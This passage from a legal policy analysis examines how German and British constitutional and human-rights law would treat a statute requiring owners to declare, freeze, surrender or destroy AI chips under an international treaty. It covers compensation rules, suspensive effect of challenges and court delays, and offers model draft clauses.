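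Parliament should also let the national authority take chips by individual order instead of transferring title to every covered chip in the statute itself. The court accepts expropriation directly by statute only in narrow circumstances, because it denies owners the chance to contest an order in the administrative courts.

### Why the firm cannot give up its chips and sue later

German courts once let owners accept a measure and seek compensation afterwards, much as American courts do. Lege (2012), in *Art. 14 GG für Fortgeschrittene*, explains that for many years the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, generously compensated owners who could not use their land as they wished.

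The Constitutional Court ended that practice in its gravel-extraction decision (1981). A landowner had dug for gravel down into the groundwater, and officials refused him a permit to continue because his pits were close to a town's wells. He sued the state for compensation rather than challenging the refusal in the administrative courts, arguing that the state had in effect expropriated him.

The Constitutional Court held that an owner who considers a measure an expropriation can claim compensation only if a statute provides for it. If no statute does, the owner must ask an administrative court to annul the measure. That court examines whether the measure is lawful, including whether the statute authorizing it has a proper compensation rule. The civil courts decide only disputes about the amount.

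The 64-chip firm would normally have one month to challenge a removal order. If it missed the deadline, the order would become final, and if the statute did not provide for compensation, the firm could not sue for the value of its servers instead. A careful lawyer would therefore advise all owners to challenge any removal order they receive.

Lege notes that the Federal Court of Justice still awards compensation in some cases without a statutory basis, which he considers constitutionally questionable. The firm might recover something that way, but the civil courts generally expect an owner to have challenged the measure first, so the government would still face many lawsuits.

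### Is shredding a chip an expropriation?

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German parliament set fixed closing dates for the country's nuclear power plants. It also cancelled the extra operating time, 12 years on average, that it had granted the plants a few months earlier. Subsidiaries of the energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained that parliament had expropriated them.

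The court disagreed that the closing dates were an expropriation. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), property is expropriated only if the state or somebody else acquires it. The companies still owned their power stations and nobody had acquired anything, so the closing dates only limited their ownership. The size of the loss does not affect this classification. Universität Bonn's *Beispielsfall 1*, a teaching case, stresses that the test is purely formal, even when the burden comes close to that of an expropriation.

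A law that limits ownership can still require the state to pay owners. If the law takes property from owners but no one acquires it, the court examines more strictly whether the burden is proportionate, and parliament must consider whether the law is acceptable only with payment. The court also considers how far the owners are responsible for the reason the state is acting.

| What happens to the 64 chips | Likely German classification | Is payment due? |
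|---|---|---|
| The firm may not sell them before removal | Limit on ownership | Usually not |
| They move to a monitored hall and the firm uses them remotely | Limit on ownership | Perhaps, for unusual hardship |
| The state acquires them for its own data centre | Expropriation | Always |
| The firm must have them shredded | Limit on ownership | Probably |
| The state takes title and then shreds them | Disputed | Probably |

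The last row is uncertain because the court did not treat every transfer to the state as an expropriation. Its example was property confiscated after a criminal conviction, which the state has no interest of its own in acquiring. Officials who took title to chips only to shred them could argue that the state had no interest of its own in acquiring them either. But the firm, unlike a convicted owner, bought its servers lawfully, so parliament would be unwise to rely on that argument to avoid paying compensation.

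The court upheld the cancellation of the nuclear companies' extra operating time without compensation, partly because parliament had repeatedly signalled that nuclear power would end. But parliament had to make up for investments the companies had made in reliance on the extension, and for electricity allowances from 2002 that two of them could no longer fully use. Similarly, a chip owner who bought servers after the treaty was signed would have a weaker claim than one who bought them years earlier.

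The government could also use the ruling to defend the treaty's purpose. The court let parliament respond to Fukushima even though the accident had produced no new findings about the danger of German reactors. By the same reasoning, parliament could probably limit AI chips after a serious incident abroad without proving that any German data centre was about to cause a disaster.

The litigation did not delay the closures, because the court left the disputed dates in force and gave parliament until June 30, 2018 to correct the law. Parliament's correction failed a second review in 2020, and the government did not agree to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation until March 2021, almost ten years after it had changed the law. The 64-chip firm, unlike a large company, probably could not survive such a wait.

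State-owned companies normally cannot rely on constitutional rights, but the court made an exception for Vattenfall, which belonged to the Swedish state, because the Basic Law is open to European law. So a German data centre owned by the Chinese state might not benefit from the exception.

### Why a catch-all promise to pay is not enough

A drafter unsure which measures require compensation might add a clause promising it for any measure that turns out to be an expropriation. German statutes have long used such clauses, including a Cold War law on managing the economy in an emergency.

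The court examined a clause of this kind in its 1999 monument-protection ruling, which concerned a listed villa that was of no use to its owner and only cost money. The law of Rhineland-Palatinate, a German state, allowed a monument to be demolished only in the public interest, so officials could not take the owner's interests into account. The state argued that its general compensation clause made up for this.

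The court rejected that argument and gave the state until June 30, 2001 to change the law. The state parliament's research service set out the consequences in Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Auswirkungen der Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 2.3.1999* (2000). A rule that makes up for a heavy burden must meet three conditions:

- It needs a basis in statute, partly because only parliament may commit public money.
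- It must first try to avoid the burden, for example through exemptions, transitional periods or technical measures. Money comes second.
- The authority that restricts the property must decide at the same time, at least in principle, whether the owner will be paid.

An owner has a month to decide whether to accept an order or challenge it, and needs to know before then whether it comes with money. An order telling the 64-chip firm to shred its servers should therefore state whether the firm will receive a settlement, though the exact amount can be set later.

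The firm could also use the preference for avoiding harm to argue against an order to switch off its chips. It could ask why officials had not limited the links between its servers or let it work remotely from a monitored hall. It would have to make this argument in a challenge to the order, because the Bundesverfassungsgericht held in the nuclear case that owners cannot accept a disproportionate limit and demand money instead.

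### How a letter can stop a removal order

In Germany, unlike in the United States, an owner's formal objection or lawsuit normally suspends an administrative order automatically, under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. If 2,000 owners objected to a removal order, officials could not collect their chips until the objections and lawsuits were resolved, which could take more than a year.

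A federal statute can remove this suspensive effect for a whole class of orders. Without such a statute, officials can order immediate enforcement in an individual case, but they must explain in writing why the public interest requires it. Officials could manage this for ten large data centres, but for thousands of small clusters they would be tempted to copy the same explanation into every order, and courts could reject it as too general.

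Even if parliament removes the automatic suspension, a firm can immediately ask a court to restore it, and the court weighs the firm's prospects of success and the harm to each side. Parliament could not safely abolish this right to apply, because Article 19 of the Basic Law guarantees effective protection by the courts. Parliament could keep automatic suspension for destruction, where a mistake is permanent, and remove it for declarations, standstill orders and relocation.

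The standstill order is easier to protect if the statute imposes it directly on every owner. The firm then has no individual order to object to and would have to ask the Constitutional Court to suspend an Act of Parliament, which the Court does only in exceptional cases. A local judge who thought the Act unconstitutional could not strike it down and would have to refer the question to the Constitutional Court, but might protect the firm in the meantime.

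German law also lets officials take possession of property before they complete an expropriation. *Enteignungen für die Wiedernutzbarmachung* (Frenz 2023) discusses takings for opencast coal mining. The higher administrative court in Münster upheld early possession of land at Lützerath, a hamlet in the path of the Garzweiler mine. In a motorway case in Thuringia, officials took possession of quarry land in May 2005 but did not complete the expropriation or set the compensation of about €864,000 until November 2008. A chip statute could use the same method to meet the treaty's deadline, but a 42-month wait for compensation would last most of a chip's useful life. The statute should therefore require a first payment when officials collect the chips.

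### The Energy Security Act as a model

Germany's Energy Security Act dates from the oil crisis of the 1970s. Its older part provides for compensation if a measure amounts to an expropriation, much like the catch-all clauses that later caused problems. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament added more detailed powers over companies that run critical energy infrastructure. The government can place such a company under trusteeship for up to six months at a time and, as a last resort, expropriate it on terms set out in the Act.

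Under a trusteeship, the owner keeps its shares but someone else makes the decisions. On September 16, 2022, the economy ministry put two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the control of the federal network regulator. They owned stakes in three refineries, including one at Schwedt that supplies much of Berlin's fuel. The companies sued, but the trusteeship continued during the case, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld it on March 14, 2023. The ministry had not given the companies a hearing first, and the court accepted this because advance warning could have let them move money out of reach.

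Drafters of a chip law could copy three features: control without a transfer of ownership, expiry unless officials renew their decision, and a single court for the most important cases. The Rosneft ruling would also support freezing a large data centre without warning, because a warned owner could move or misuse the chips. But cases from thousands of small owners would overwhelm the Federal Administrative Court, so the 64-chip firm's case should go to a local administrative court.

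The Act deals with energy supplies, so it cannot itself cover chips. It also protects companies that the country wants to keep running, whereas a chip treaty may require hardware to be shut down. The courts have tested its trusteeship power much more than its expropriation power, so drafters should not assume that the compensation rules for expropriation would suit a market in which prices fall every few months.

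A German clause could read:

> The authority may by order acquire covered chips for storage or permitted use in a monitored facility under the Agreement. The Federal Republic shall pay the price that the Annex to this Act lists for the model and year, half of it on collection. If the authority orders an owner to destroy chips, or to keep them switched off for more than 90 days, the same order shall grant a settlement based on that price, unless the owner has knowingly broken this Act or receives equivalent computing power. An objection or lawsuit suspends only an order to destroy chips.

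Parliament would have to update the price list often, and it should let owners show that their chips are unusually valuable. Otherwise a firm could argue that chips differ too much for a fixed price.

### What British courts can and cannot do

The United Kingdom has no constitutional text that ranks above an Act of Parliament. If an Act requires owners to surrender their chips, British courts must apply it, but they can test it against the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 brought into domestic law.

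Judges must read an Act compatibly with the Convention if its words allow. If they cannot, a higher court may declare the Act incompatible. The declaration does not suspend the Act or help the person who obtained it, so the 64-chip firm could win a declaration in the Supreme Court and still have to hand over its servers. Governments do usually respond to a declaration by changing the law.

Ministers' regulations and individual orders are easier to challenge than an Act. A court can set them aside if the minister exceeded the powers in the Act, followed an unfair procedure or violated Convention rights when the Act left room to respect them. The basic duties to declare, freeze and deliver chips should therefore appear in the Act itself, along with the initial limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Ministers would still need to make regulations when that limit changed, and owners could challenge those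 regulations.

A short time limit on such challenges is safer than barring them altogether. British judges interpret clauses that exclude judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions, very narrowly, even when the words look absolute, so a ban could lead to a long dispute over the clause itself. The normal time limit is already three months at most, and an Act could reduce it.

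### The fair-balance test

Article 1 of the first Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. A state may deprive owners of property in the public interest and under conditions set by law, and may control how they use it. In both cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state has struck a fair balance between the interests of the community and those of the owner. Germany is bound by the Protocol too, but Article 14 of its Basic Law usually gives German owners stronger arguments at home.

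*James v. United Kingdom* (1986) shows how much freedom the test leaves. A 1967 law let tenants with long leases buy their houses from the landlord. Trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate lost about 80 properties in a wealthy part of London. Under one of the law's formulas, the tenant paid for the land but not for the building. The court found no violation. It said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, but that economic or social reform may justify paying less than full market value.

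*Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986) is closer to a chip programme because it concerned a whole industry. Parliament had nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. It based compensation on the average value their shares would have had over six months in 1973 and 1974, before the government that nationalised them was elected. Some companies had become much more valuable by 1977, and their former owners complained that the payments were far too low. The court accepted the formula, partly because the threat of nationalisation could have distorted later prices.

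The 64-chip firm in the earlier example would benefit from a valuation date before the treaty's announcement, because its chips were worth $1.4 million then and $600,000 afterwards. Under *Lithgow*, Parliament may choose the earlier date but probably does not have to. The firm could argue from *James* that $600,000 is not reasonably related to the chips' value, because the government's own policy caused most of the fall.

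The court can also require compensation, or a similar remedy, when the state restricts property without taking it. *Mott v. Environment Agency* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a man who caught salmon in the Severn estuary under a lease. To protect the fish, the agency cut his permitted catch from an average of about 600 a year to around 30 or fewer. The justices held that he had borne an excessive burden without compensation, although he kept his lease. An order to keep chips switched off for a long time could burden the 64-chip firm in the same way. Most restrictions do not go that far, and the justices stressed that regulators generally need not pay for environmental controls.

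### The handgun ban

The nearest British example of compelled surrender is the 1997 ban on almost all private handguns. Parliament passed it in two Acts after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, in March 1996. Owners handed in about 162,000 weapons, and the government paid them roughly £90 million. They could choose a flat rate, a listed price or an individual valuation.

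Gun dealers complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the payments covered their guns and equipment but not the loss of their businesses. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), the court declared one dealer's complaint inadmissible, without a full hearing on the merits. It held that the Protocol did not protect future income as a possession, and that Parliament was entitled to decide that public safety required the ban. The court rejected similar complaints from other dealers and shooters later that year.

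These decisions suggest that Britain could require the 64-chip firm to surrender its servers if it paid for the hardware, and that Britain probably would not owe the firm the profits it expected from renting them out. But the handgun ban followed a massacre, and handgun owners already needed police certificates. Most chip owners would have no certificate and no reason to expect a ban, so a court might examine more closely a scheme that left them with large debts.

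The choice of payment is worth copying because a small owner could take the listed price and avoid paying a valuer, while an owner of specially built servers could ask for a valuation. The police already knew from firearm certificates who owned most legal handguns, whereas a chip authority would have to build its register first.

### When Parliament refuses to pay

During the Second World War, British forces destroyed oil installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three votes to two that the Crown owed the oil companies compensation. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the common law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully destroyed during war or in contemplation of it. The Act also applied to past events, so it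 ended the companies' lawsuit even though they had won the main point.

The case resembles the destruction of chips more closely than the handgun ban does, because the Crown wanted to deny the property to others rather than use it. The 1965 Act would not cover a chip treaty in peacetime. It shows only that Parliament can cancel a claim after the courts have recognised it. If Parliament cancelled chip owners' claims in this way today, a court could declare the new Act incompatible with the Convention, and the owners would have a strong case in Strasbourg.

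If an Act on chips did not mention compensation, British judges would probably presume that Parliament meant owners to be paid. In *Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), which concerned the army's occupation of a London hotel during the First World War, the House of Lords held that the government had to pay under an existing statute and could not rely on the royal prerogative instead. Judges since then have expected clear words before they accept that an Act allows property to be taken without compensation. Omitting compensation from the Act is therefore less risky than in Germany, but owners and the government would have to litigate the amount.

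The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* shows how quickly Parliament can act. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing the country's last two working blast furnaces, in Scunthorpe. Blast furnaces are hard to restart once they go cold. The government recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and the bill became law the same day. The Act lets a minister order a steel company to keep equipment running. Ignoring an order is a crime, and if the company refuses, officials can enter by force and run the equipment themselves.

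Like a German trusteeship, the steel law gives the state control without changing ownership. It leaves compensation to later regulations, which was tolerable for a single company that was losing money and negotiating with ministers. This would work poorly for hundreds of chip owners, whose lenders would want to know how much compensation to expect. One day of debate also leaves little time to find drafting errors, such as a definition of "covered cluster" that includes a gaming café.

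### The firm's remedies and the likely delay

The times below are rough estimates, except those taken from the nuclear and Rosneft cases. In each scenario, the authority has ordered the 64-chip firm to give up its servers.

| Route | Do the chips stay put meanwhile? | Likely time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: challenge to an order under a silent statute | Yes, automatically | More than a year, before appeals |
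| Germany: the same challenge after a statute removes suspensive effect | Only if a judge restores it | Weeks or a few months for the interim decision |
| Germany: case in the Federal Administrative Court alone | Only if the court says so | About six months at the Rosneft pace |
| Germany: constitutional complaint against the statute | Only in exceptional cases | About five years at the nuclear pace |
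| UK: declaration of incompatibility | No | One to three years, with appeals |
| UK: judicial review of an order | Only if a judge grants interim relief | Days or weeks for interim relief, months for the ruling |
| Strasbourg, after domestic courts | No, in practice | Several years |

In Germany, the firm's strongest legal argument would be that the compensation rule is missing or faulty. The government can remove both that argument and the automatic suspension with two well-drafted sentences. Most of the remaining delay would then come from judges who restored suspension for particular owners, whose chips would remain under the standstill order.

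In the United Kingdom, the firm's best hope is to challenge a fault in the order it receives, such as a wrong count or an unfair procedure. A judge who suspended the order would normally protect only that firm. If the firm challenged the Act itself, it would lose its chips first and could hope only for compensation from the European Court of Human Rights. It would have to apply there within four months of the final decision in Britain. *Lithgow*, a case in that court, ended nine years after the nationalisation at issue.

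The British government could therefore meet the 120-day deadline without promising to pay anyone. It would still have good reasons to pay early. Owners who expect nothing are more likely to hide their chips, and lenders might stop financing data centres in a country that could take their security for free. A British clause could read:

> An owner shall deliver covered chips on the date in a removal notice. Within 30 days of delivery, the Secretary of State shall pay the listed price for the model and year. An owner may instead ask an independent tribunal to set the payment at the chips' market value on the day before governments announced the Agreement, less ordinary depreciation. The owner shall receive the listed price in the meantime. A secured lender shall be paid first from either sum. A person may challenge a notice in the High Court within 30 days of receiving it. The notice remains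 in force unless the court suspends it.

The clause follows *Lithgow* in choosing a date before the announcement, and the handgun scheme in offering a choice of payment.
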